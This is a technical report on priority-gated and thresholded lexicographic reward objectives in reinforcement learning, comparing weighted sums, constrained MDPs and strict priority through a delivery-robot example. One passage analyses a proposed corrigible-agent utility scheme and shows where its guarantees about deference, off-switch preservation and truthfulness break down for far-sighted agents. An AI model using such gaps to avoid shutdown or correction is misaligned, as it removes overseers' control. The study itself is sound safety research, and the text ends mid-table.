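# Priority-Gated Objectives in Reward Design: Putting Safety Constraints Before Secondary Goals

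## Rewards with several objectives and what a gate adds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers usually want the reward to serve several goals at once. For example, a delivery robot should be quick and should not run into anyone. A priority-gated objective ranks these goals instead of adding them up. A secondary objective, such as speed, comfort or task reward, counts only to the extent that a safety condition holds. Engineers have tried this idea on robots, simulated cars and language models.

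At each step the agent is in some state (for the robot, its position and speed and the locations of nearby people), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy from then on.

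Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give each objective its own reward function and describe a policy by a vector of expected returns, one entry per objective. If one policy is safer and another is faster, the designer needs a rule for deciding which vector is better. Scalarisation is any rule that turns several objectives into one number or one ranking. The usual choice is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. It works with ordinary learning algorithms because a weighted sum of rewards is still a single reward. But as Tercan and Prabhu point out, the designer has to put quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions on one scale.

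### Three policies and a weight

Suppose training can produce three policies for the delivery robot. Policy A moves slowly and stops for every shadow, B moves at a walking pace, and C hurries. Safety is the probability that the robot completes a run without hitting anyone, and task value is what a run earns on average. The weighted sum is *w* × safety + task value, so which policy scores highest depends on *w*.

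| Policy | Safety | Task value | Sum at *w* = 100 | Sum at *w* = 1,000 | Sum at *w* = 5,000 | Sum at *w* = 5,000, task values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 10 | 109.9 | 1,009 | **5,005** | 5,095 |
| B | 0.99 | 40 | 139 | **1,030** | 4,990 | 5,350 |
| C | 0.90 | 100 | **190** | 1,000 | 4,600 | **5,500** |

The weight *w* sets how much earnings the designer will give up for safety. At *w* = 1,000, one percentage point of safety counts as much as 10 units of earnings. Moving from C to B gives up 60 units for 0.09 of safety, which raises the weighted total only if *w* exceeds about 667. Moving from B to A gives up another 30 units for only 0.009 of safety, which raises the total only if *w* exceeds about 3,333. A designer who wants 99 per cent safety therefore needs a weight between those two figures, and can calculate them only by already knowing what the three policies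 earn.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the general complaint that designers have no formula they could check before training to convert a desired level of safety into the right trade-off weight. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

The last column of the table shows a worse problem, which arises when customers pay ten times as much and the three policies earn 100, 400 and 1,000. The policies are as dangerous as before, and safety matters just as much, but the weight of 5,000 that used to select the most cautious policy now selects the most reckless one. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for safe learning, gives a simpler example of the same problem. A self-driving car earns money for each completed trip and pays a fixed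 fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is more profitable.

### What the gate changes

A tier is one level in a priority order of objectives, and a gate is a rule that lets a lower tier count only as far as a condition on a higher tier is met. With a gate at 0.99 on the robot's safety, C fails the condition and A and B pass, so the choice is B, which earns more than A. After the tenfold rise, C still fails and B still earns more than A, 400 against 100, so the choice stays the same. Even a thousandfold rise would not change it, because higher earnings cannot make up for failing the safety condition.

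The exact form of this rule is a thresholded lexicographic order. A plain lexicographic order compares options on the first objective and consults the next only in a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical paper motivated by AI safety, points out that under this order an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outranks a large gain on the second, and that no fixed weight reproduces this strictness in every decision problem. In the robot example, the plain order picks A because 0.999 is higher than 0.99, and it would pick A however much B earned. The threshold avoids this by treating all values at or above it as equal. Replacing each safety figure $s$ with $\min(s, 0.99)$ gives the three policies scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90. A and B now tie, so the choice between them depends on earnings.

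A gate stops task value from making up for poor safety below the threshold, but it ignores differences in safety above the threshold, which is why A and B tie. B hits someone in one run out of a hundred, ten times as often as A. If A earned 39 instead of 10, the gate would still choose B and accept ten times the accidents for one extra unit of earnings. A weighted sum at *w* = 1,000 would sensibly switch to A, by 1,038 to 1,030.

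Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the danger measure further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the threshold should be set there. This is convincing for a robot that keeps two metres from people instead of one, but much less so for a machine that makes a hundred runs a day with a one-in-a-hundred chance of collision on each run.

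The gate at 0.99 is a hard gate, which is either fully open or fully closed. A smooth gate instead multiplies the secondary reward by a factor that falls continuously towards zero as safety worsens.

Much of the research on safe learning states the problem in a neighbouring form, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Here the agent maximises expected reward while expected safety cost stays below a limit:

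$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. Charge the robot a cost of 1 for any run with an accident, set $d$ = 0.01, and the answer is again B. The two forms part ways when no policy meets the condition. With a required safety of 0.9995 the constrained problem has no solution, while the thresholded order falls back on the safest policy available, A. A CMDP also has no ranking among its constraints. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one for a simulated car. When their car cannot satisfy every requirement, it should keep the more important ones, with safety ahead of traffic rules and comfort.

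The standard tool for solving a CMDP is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that an algorithm adjusts until the constraint holds. The agent maximises $J_r - \lambda (J_c - d)$, and $\lambda$ rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit. For the robot, $\lambda$ starts at 0, where the best policy is C. Its accident rate of 0.10 exceeds the limit of 0.01, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 667, B becomes the best policy, the accident rate falls to the limit, and $\lambda$ stops rising. If earnings then rise tenfold, C becomes the best policy again until $\lambda$ passes 6,667.

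The weight is still there, but a search now finds it. OpenAI describes the appeal as "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". The drawback is that the robot runs policy C during the climb. Ray and colleagues hoped that the constrained formulation would also ensure safety during training, but Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, judge that the established methods of this family generally do not guarantee it, despite their success in experiments.

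### Which quantity, what value, what scope

"Safety first" leaves three things open, and two engineers who both endorse it can build gates that behave quite differently.

The designer has to choose which quantity opens the gate. It could be the probability of an accident, the number of unsafe steps or the distance to the nearest person. In the Safety Gym experiments, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so touching a small block that represents a fragile vase adds the same cost as touching a moving object. A gate based on the total cost would not steer the robot towards the less harmful of the two.

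The value at which the gate opens can be set as a threshold or a tolerance. A threshold is a fixed figure. A tolerance, which some papers call slack, is a permitted shortfall from the best attainable value. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and a demand to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time is a tolerance. In the robot example, a tolerance of 0.009 below the best available safety gives the same result as a threshold of 0.99. But on a crowded street where even the most careful policy manages only 0.95, no policy meets the threshold, so the gate stays closed. The tolerance admits any policy with a safety of at least 0.941, so the robot still makes its deliveries. The right choice depends on whether the robot is allowed to stay at home.

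The condition's scope is the easiest choice to overlook. It can be a single step, a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in an episode), or an average over many trajectories. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common versions, which differ mainly in scope and in whether the condition must hold on average, with some probability, or always.

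The robot's gate applies to whole trajectories. Mestres and colleagues write such a condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every state of the trajectory is safe}) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

and $\delta$ = 0.01 gives the gate at 0.99. They stress that a limit on the average total cost is not equivalent to this, and two imaginary robots show why. Over a hundred runs, the first has ten runs with one unsafe step each. The second has ninety-nine clean runs and one dreadful run with ten unsafe steps. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per run, so a limit on the average cannot tell them apart. Their probabilities of a fully safe run are 0.90 and 0.99, and the trajectory gate admits only the second.

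A designer can guarantee the trajectory condition by setting a strict enough limit on the average. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at or below 0.01 guarantees that a trajectory is safe with probability at least 0.99. Wachi and colleagues describe this inequality as a conservative substitute for the harder trajectory condition. The limit also rules out the second robot, even though that robot already met the trajectory condition.

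Conditions on single steps can mislead in the opposite direction. A robot that is safe with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, stays safe for a hundred steps only about 37 per cent of the time. It would need roughly 0.9999 per step to reach 0.99 for the run. Li and Czarnecki warn of a related problem with the thresholded learning method they started from. Applying a threshold state by state does not ensure that the policy as a whole reaches it, even where some policy could. Single-step conditions are still useful, especially where the permitted value changes along the way, such as the speed limits Wachi and colleagues mention that vary during a drive.

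### From a hungry donkey to AI safety

Li and Czarnecki trace the idea of ranking objectives with cut-off values to Waltz's hierarchical criteria in optimisation theory. The idea entered reinforcement learning with *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998), whose guiding example is a donkey standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other. Unwilling to lose either, it stays in the middle guarding both and starves.

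Gábor and colleagues minimise the number of stolen plates on the condition that the donkey eats enough to live. They cap the value of eating at the critical amount, so all policies that keep the donkey alive rank equally on eating, and they choose among these policies by the number of plates stolen. In this report's terms, eating is the higher tier, the critical amount is the threshold and the plates are the secondary objective. They recognised that the cap matters because a lower-ranked criterion is useful only if the main one leaves several solutions to choose from. They mention the weighted sum as another reasonable compromise and decline to argue against it.

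Safety was not the main subject for Gábor and colleagues, although they note that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put the defence of humans before a robot's other duties, have the same ordered structure. In their experiment, a learner played noughts and crosses with two criteria, first to win or at least draw, and second to finish quickly. Tested across all the positions that its opponent could force, this learner avoided defeat in 85 to 100 per cent of endings, against 73 to 76 per cent for a learner with the first criterion only. Gábor and colleagues attributed the improvement to exploration rather than priority ordering, because the second criterion happened to make untried moves look attractive. When they added ordinary exploration to the single-criterion learner, it did about as well. The paper's lasting contribution was thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method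 that applies the cut-offs to action values.

Safety researchers came to such orderings about twenty years later because they were dissatisfied with single-number objectives. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require weighing several factors that may conflict. They argued that maximising a single expected utility supports this poorly, and proposed keeping the utilities as a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule, a family that includes thresholds. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) used lexicographic learning directly to impose safety constraints on an agent.

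Ray and colleagues add that keeping safety separate from the task is practical because the safety requirements can be reused. A reward for assembling one kind of widget is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They also report the standard objection that someone must still write or learn the cost function, so the separation only moves the problem of mistakes from the reward to the cost function.

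Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, leave open whether to use a gate, so that some objectives always take priority until they reach a threshold. They prefer a smooth rule that punishes losses on any objective more heavily than it rewards gains. On a toy problem about breakable bottles, an agent with that rule reached a solution faster than one that first secured a set amount of safety and only then turned to performance.

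## Strict priority and why a weighted sum cannot always express it

Whether a designer can write "safety first" as a single number is an old question in decision theory, the formal study of choice between uncertain prospects. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a single number can represent. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy for the delivery robot amounts to a lottery over good runs and bad ones. The theorem assumes four things about whoever is choosing:

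- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, likes *x* at least as much as *z*.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the chooser prefers.
- Continuity: if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, some mixture of *x* and *z* is exactly as good as *y*.

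Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

Continuity requires the designer to trade safety against reward at some finite rate. Suppose the possible outcomes are a safe run that earns 100, a safe run that earns 10, and an accident. Continuity implies that, at some positive probability of an accident, a gamble between the accident and the 100 is as good as a sure 10. If the designer sets that probability at 1 per cent, the accident must have a utility of −8,900, because 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 8,900 = 10. A designer who prefers the sure 10 however small the probability of an accident is rejecting continuity.

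Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if preferences satisfy only the other three axioms, utilities still exist, but each outcome needs a list of numbers instead of one. The chooser averages the lists entry by entry and compares the results lexicographically. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered this idea. Peter Fishburn later gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*.

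Mehran Shakerinava, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman build on Hausner's theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. In their statement of the theorem, adding any multiple of the first entry to the second leaves the ranking unchanged. So under a strict order, it makes no sense to ask how many units of earnings an accident is worth.

### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the lists must be. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two entries are enough. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, $o^\dagger$, and assume an axiom they call Safety First:

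$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \qquad \text{for all safe lotteries } p, q \text{ and every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This holds even if $p$ earns a fortune and $q$ earns almost nothing.

Strict priority violates continuity. Let $p$ be a safe run earning 100 and $q$ a safe run earning 10. A mixture of $p$ with the accident is worse than $q$ if the accident has any chance of happening, and better than $q$ if it has none. No probability of the accident makes the two equally good.

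It follows, as a lemma, that the chooser compares the probability of safety first, and compares task value only if those probabilities are equal. The robot example illustrates the proof. Policy A is safe with probability 0.999 and policy C with probability 0.90, so both have at least a 0.001 chance of an accident. Independence lets us remove that shared chance from both. A is then certain to be safe, while C still has an accident about 9.9 per cent of the time, so by Safety First the chooser prefers A, however much C's safe runs earn. If the two policies had been equally safe, independence would have removed all the accidents and left only the safe runs to compare.

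The resulting utility is (0, task utility) for a safe outcome and (−1, 0) for the unsafe one. On average, the first entry is minus the probability of an accident, and the second is the probability of safety times the average task utility of the safe runs. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a similar, earlier theorem for preferences that are continuous on one set of outcomes and have incommensurable outcomes outside it.

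Robots collect reward step by step, so Shakerinava and colleagues add the assumption that past events do not affect preferences over what comes next. For an event $e$ that does not end the run, followed by a future $\tau$, the utility is then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau)\big).$$

The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A reward of 10 now, followed by a future that is safe with probability 0.9, therefore adds only 9 to the task entry. If the run ends in an accident, the rewards the robot earned earlier in that run contribute nothing to the task entry. This closely resembles a gate inside the reward, but here it follows from the axioms rather than from a design choice.

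### Penalty, constraint and strict order

Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways to handle risk (the probability of an accident) and cost (minus the expected task value). A strict order minimizes risk first and then cost, a penalty adds weighted risk to the cost, and a constrained problem minimizes cost while keeping risk within a limit. In their appendix's example, an agent travels to a target with an unsafe region in the way. The cost is the length of the path, and the risk is the share of the path inside the region. The strict order sends the agent around the region, while the penalty in their illustration gives a shorter path that crosses part of it. The constrained problem can give either path, depending on the limit. With a limit of zero, it gives the same path as the strict order because a risk-free path exists.

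| Problem | Objective | Robot's choice | After a tenfold rise in pay | Is one deterministic policy best from every start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $\lambda$ = 5,000 | minimise $C + \lambda R$ | A | C | Yes |
| Constraint, $d$ = 0.01 | minimise $C$ subject to $R \le d$ | B | B | Not always |
| Strict order | minimise $R$, then $C$ | A | A | Yes |

To illustrate the last column, suppose the robot comes to a street crossing. Waiting for a gap in the traffic earns 10 with no risk of an accident, while dashing across earns 100 with an accident probability of 0.02. If the limit on accident probability is 0.01, a robot that always makes the same choice must wait. The best policy is to choose at random, dashing half the time, which earns 55 on average and has an accident probability of exactly 0.01.

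Suppose the robot starts across town, and half of its customers cancel before it reaches the crossing. Those runs earn nothing and carry no risk. This robot can dash every time it reaches the crossing, since its average risk per run is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. So the right behaviour at the same crossing depends on where the run began.

The problem is that these preferences violate independence. When the robot chooses between waiting and dashing, waiting is better because dashing breaks the limit. But if both options are mixed with the same 50 per cent chance of a cancelled run, dashing becomes better. Shakerinava and colleagues note that CMDPs violate both independence and continuity, whereas the strict order violates only continuity. Under the strict order, the robot waits at the crossing regardless of what happened earlier.

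Their general theorem is that, in a finite problem, a policy is optimal from every start state exactly when it takes a lexicographically best action in every state. Picking one such action per state is enough, so a deterministic optimal policy always exists. The proof requires discounting in every tier, but the safety entry above is undiscounted. This hardly matters for runs of bounded length, because a designer can work out the best actions backwards from the last step, as long as the state includes the time remaining.

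### When a large weight is enough

None of this means that a weighted sum always fails. Suppose any two different safety levels differ by at least $\delta$, and task values span at most $D$ from lowest to highest. Moving to a safer policy then gains at least $w\delta$ in the weighted sum and loses at most $D$. Any weight with

$$w > \frac{D}{\delta}$$

therefore ranks the safer policy higher every time. Between equally safe policies the safety terms cancel and task value decides. That is the strict order exactly.

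For the robot, the smallest gap in safety is 0.009 (between A and B) and the earnings span 90 (from 10 to 100), so the bound is 10,000. The example needs a smaller weight than this. Ranking A above B requires the largest weight, about 3,333, so 3,334 is enough to rank the policies A, B, C.

A robot with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between their differing safety levels. Some finite weight on safety therefore ranks the policy that is best under strict priority highest. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may suffice in a known and fixed environment. But to choose the weight, the designer needs to know the gap, which can be tiny and changes with the environment.

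As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the bound goes to infinity. Suppose the robot can choose any speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earning $100v$ per run with a safety of $1 - 0.1v^2$. At full speed it matches policy C. For weights above 500, the weighted sum is highest at $v = 500/w$. A weight of 1,000 gives half speed and one accident in 40 runs, while a weight of 10,000 gives a twentieth of full speed and one accident in 4,000 runs. No finite weight brings the speed down to zero, because a small increase from zero adds earnings in proportion to $v$ but risk only in proportion to $v^2$. The strict order requires a speed of zero, at which the robot earns nothing, so most people would prefer the robot with the weight of 10,000.

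Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves the yes-or-no version of the bound. The paper takes up Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. In its small simulated world, a neural network can bring water to a thirsty person or carry on with its own task. When the network's own values for its actions can lie anywhere between −*M* and *M*, and every forbidden action carries a penalty *c*, the network is certain to choose a permitted action if and only if *c* > 2*M*. The inequality is strict because a forbidden action can tie for first place at *c* = 2*M*. This is the $D/\delta$ bound with $D$ = 2*M* and $\delta$ = 1, since an action is either permitted or not.

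If the network's own values have no upper limit, a large enough task value can outweigh any finite penalty. In Balogh's world, helping earns a token of thanks worth 3. With a penalty of 10, neglect scores higher than helping once the network's own task is worth more than 13. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,003. Balogh therefore uses a veto, which removes forbidden actions from the choice.

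As an alternative to a veto, Balogh also describes a finite score that works for unbounded values. It compresses the values of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1 and those of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2. A single number can therefore express strict priority here, although no weighted sum can. This method fails when safety varies continuously, because each of the uncountably many safety levels would need its own interval on the number line. The line has room for only countably many intervals that do not overlap.

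### Two attempts to use a finite weight

In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried to find such a weight automatically. While earlier methods searched for it by repeatedly training an agent under different weights, they first train a single agent with a lexicographic algorithm from Skalse and colleagues, which adjusts a multiplier on the safety objective during training. They then use the multiplier's final value as a fixed weight and train a new agent on the weighted sum with an ordinary algorithm.

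The experiment used a simulated car with obstacles in its lane. Over three training runs, the multiplier settled at about 5.7, with little variation. The car trained with lexicographic priority avoided crashing in 98.7 per cent of episodes and reached the goal equally often. The car trained on the weighted sum never crashed, but it drove well below the required minimum of 20 km/h and always ran out of time before reaching the goal.

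Mayoral-Macau and colleagues blame the safety reward, which gave the car up to 0.625 per step for staying centred in the right-hand lane. The penalty for driving at 10 km/h was only 0.35, so the car could gain more from staying centred than it lost by driving slowly. They also suspect that training had settled on a poor solution, and their figures support this. The reported averages imply a safety reward of roughly 0.1 per step for the creeping car and 0.3 for the lexicographic one. The creeping car did worse on both objectives, so a better policy existed under the same weight, but ordinary training did not find it.

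They still count the method a success because the new car was at least as safe as the old one. That is generous, since the method is meant to put the task second, not to ignore it. The same weight did better on a harder road, where a newly trained car avoided crashes and reached the goal in 98 per cent of episodes but ignored the right-hand lane. Nothing guarantees such results, because a multiplier that balances two training signals at the end of one run is not an estimate of $D/\delta$.

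Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, sets the weights by proof instead. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility terms, in this order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for human approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off;
2. preserving access to the off switch;
3. truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise;
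4. low impact, a penalty of up to 1 for changing what the agent could still achieve across a range of other goals;
5. task reward, kept between −*B* and *B*.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$ with large enough gaps between the weights. The condition for honesty shows how the gaps work. A lie costs $2\alpha_3$. The most it could gain on the lower tiers is $\alpha_4$ from impact and $2B\alpha_5$ from the task. So Nayebi requires

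$$2\alpha_3 > \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

For low impact the condition is $|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 > 2B\alpha_5$. Here $|c_{\min}|$ takes the role of $\delta$, and the argument works only if every side effect has a penalty at least this large. With $B$ = 1 and $|c_{\min}|$ = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, where the last is the task weight, meet all the conditions. If side effects can be as small as 0.001, the fourth weight must exceed 2,000 and the three above it must be larger still.

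Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that in a one-round game every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. A second theorem allows for errors in the learned terms and in the agent's planning. Its upper limit on the probability of a violation is proportional to the size of the errors and falls as the weights meet the conditions by wider margins. Increasing the weights does not remove the errors, because it also multiplies mistakes in the safety terms. With a weight of 34, an error of 0.01 in the deference term changes the total by 0.34.

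The extension to many rounds is weak because it covers only agents that hardly plan ahead. It requires every margin to exceed $2S\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $S$ is the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by *B*) and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward a step later. The margin for low impact can never exceed $\alpha_4$, while the other conditions require $S$ to exceed $4.5\alpha_4$. Together these imply $\gamma$ < 0.1, whatever the weights. For comparison, the network in Balogh's simulated world has a discount factor of 0.95. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but larger weights also make $S$ larger, so this particular condition still cannot be met. The underlying difficulty is that a patient agent can weigh one violation now against rewards over many later steps.

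### Do secondary goals ever count?

Strict priority ranks a policy with safety 0.99900 and earnings of 10 above one with safety 0.99899 and earnings of 1,000. Choosing the first policy gives up 99 per cent of the earnings to prevent one accident in 100,000 runs. If safety is a probability with many decimal places, exact ties will be rare, and task earnings may never affect the ranking.

Moral philosophers have long debated strict priority, because many ethical theories hold that some duties outweigh any amount of lesser good. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how to apply such a theory to an action that might violate a duty. If an action is forbidden only when it is certain to violate the duty, the duty never applies, but if any risk is enough, almost everything is forbidden, since almost any action has some chance of doing almost any kind of harm.

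That leaves a threshold of acceptable risk, but two actions can each fall below the threshold while their combined risk exceeds it. Huemer considers applying the threshold to the whole series of actions, and tests this on the rule that courts must never punish the innocent. Suppose a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of the permitted risk. Over millions of trials it will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so a limit on the whole series would require closing the courts. Huemer instead recommends giving the duty a large but finite weight *W* and counting a risk *p* of violating it as *pW*, which is the weighted sum.

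But the weighted sum has an unpleasant consequence too. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three defects: it is reckless, timid or not transitive. A reckless theory risks huge gains at terrible odds for something even bigger, and a timid one passes up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Strict safety priority is timid, while a weighted sum with unlimited task value is reckless, as the robot that became dangerous when its task reward increased suggests. So a designer can't reject strict priority just because it has an ugly consequence.

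Defenders of strict priority have tried to soften it. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2025) first separates strict priority from the cruder idea that a death is infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor has three drugs for a fatal disease, and the drugs themselves kill with probability 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs are equally and infinitely bad, and the doctor may as well pick the first. Two-entry utilities correctly rank the third drug best and the first worst.

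Strict priority rules still forbid driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills if the drive has a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone, which seems strange. Smith replies that lesser goods should count once the agent has taken appropriate precautions against the greater harm, and that precautions can be appropriate without being perfect. He therefore lets the agent ignore outcomes whose probability falls below a small threshold, as Chad Lee-Stronach had proposed in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). A threshold of two in a hundred million would permit the drive.

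Smith acknowledges that the answer then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If an agent hands over a pill from an enormous pile of painkillers that contains ten poisoned ones, the chance that the pill is poisoned may be above the threshold, while the chance that it is any particular poisoned pill is below it. An agent that counts ten separate outcomes may therefore ignore them all. Smith's solution is to ignore only outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation. A crash on a short, sober drive would need one, but drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not. This is sensible as moral philosophy, but it is hard to apply in engineering. An engineer can estimate a probability by counting accidents and has no comparable way to measure abnormality.

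Strict priority works well where ties in safety are common. For example, an agent either waits for approval or doesn't, and a program either stays inside its sandbox or leaves it. Many actions satisfy such a condition completely, and the agent can choose among them by task value. In these cases $\delta$ is also large, so a finite weight can enforce strict priority if task values are bounded. Where safety varies continuously, a weighted sum cannot express strict priority, but strict priority is also least attractive there. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only settings with no acceptable trade-off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

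For continuous safety measures, the usual compromise is a threshold or a tolerance. With a threshold of 0.99, the policies at 0.99900 and 0.99899 tie, and the robot earns 1,000. This works only because all policies that meet the threshold count as equally safe, which the Safety First axiom forbids. If the designer raises the threshold to 0.999, the robot earns 10 again. Small risks still add up over many runs, as Huemer warned.

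A threshold also violates independence, as a CMDP does. A robot that must reach 0.99 can dash at most half the time if it starts at the street crossing. If it starts across town, where half the runs end early, it can dash every time and still reach 0.99. A policy that depends only on the crossing in front of the robot cannot be best for both starting points.

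## Choosing actions by safety thresholds

In each state, many learning agents estimate the value of every available action and take the best one, rather than comparing whole policies. To give such an agent a gate, a designer has to change how it decides which action is best.

The thresholded lexicographic order carries over from policies to actions. Each action has one action value per tier, with safety first, and Tercan and Prabhu clip every value except the last at its threshold $t_i$:

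$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \min\big(t_i,\; Q_i(s,a)\big).$$

As before, the agent considers the next tier only when actions tie on the current one. The last tier has no threshold because more of its objective is always better.

### Filtering the actions in one state

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a busy corner and has five possible actions. Safety is the probability of finishing the run without an accident, and the rules value is minus the expected number of traffic-rule violations. The thresholds are 0.99 for safety and −0.10 for rules.

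| Action | Safety | Rules | Earnings | Clipped safety | Clipped rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.999 | −0.30 | 15 | 0.99 | −0.30 |
| Creep | 0.996 | −0.08 | 30 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| Walk | 0.992 | −0.05 | 42 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| Cut across a lawn | 0.993 | −1.00 | 60 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Sprint | 0.950 | −0.10 | 80 | 0.95 | −0.10 |

The robot first eliminates sprinting on safety grounds. Of the remaining four actions, creeping and walking tie for the best clipped rules value, so the robot also eliminates stopping, which blocks the pavement, and cutting across the lawn. Walking earns more than creeping, so the robot walks.

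If ice lowers every safety value by 0.02, no action reaches 0.99. Clipping then changes none of the safety values, and stopping has the highest one, so the robot stops regardless of the rules or the earnings.

Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance $\tau$ instead of a fixed threshold, in a procedure called lexicographic ε-greedy selection. With a small probability ε, the agent takes a random action to explore. Otherwise, it finds the highest safety value, discards every action whose value is more than $\tau$ below it, and repeats this for the next tier with the remaining actions. If several actions remain after the last tier, it picks one at random.

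With $\tau$ = 0.005, only stopping and creeping pass the safety tier, and the robot creeps because creeping scores higher on rules. It also creeps on ice, because all the safety values have fallen by the same amount.

### Learning the values

The agent has to learn these values from experience. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$ moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards

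$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Thresholded Q-learning keeps a separate set of estimates for each tier. For a lower tier, the maximum covers only the next actions that the higher tiers accept. Without this restriction, the earnings estimate for walking would assume that the robot sprints at the next corner, which the gate forbids.

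Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári clip values during the update, so the agent stores the clipped values and passes them back from state to state. *gTLO* (2022), which presents a deep-learning method of this kind, contrasts their approach with a later variant that stores the full values and clips them only when choosing an action.

Li and Czarnecki found several faults with clipping inside the update, including a bias when an action has random results. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with safety 1.00 or a state with safety 0.96. The action's true safety is 0.98, which passes. But the agent has stored the 1.00 as 0.98, so it calculates an average of 0.97 and rejects the action. In general, $\mathbb{E}[\min(t,X)] \le \min(t,\mathbb{E}[X])$, so the stored values can be too low.

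Small errors in the learned values also cause trouble. Suppose a collision has a reward of −1 and the threshold is −0.2. The clipped value stays correct only if the next state's value is underestimated by less than $0.2 \times (1/\gamma - 1)$, which is about 0.002 at $\gamma$ = 0.99. Because their learned values were much less accurate than that, Li and Czarnecki stored the unclipped values and accepted any action within a tolerance of the best.

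They tested this on their simulated car at a junction where a major road meets a minor one. A fixed rule removed impossible lane changes before the safety tier was applied. The table gives the violation rates in 1,000 random episodes.

| Car | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
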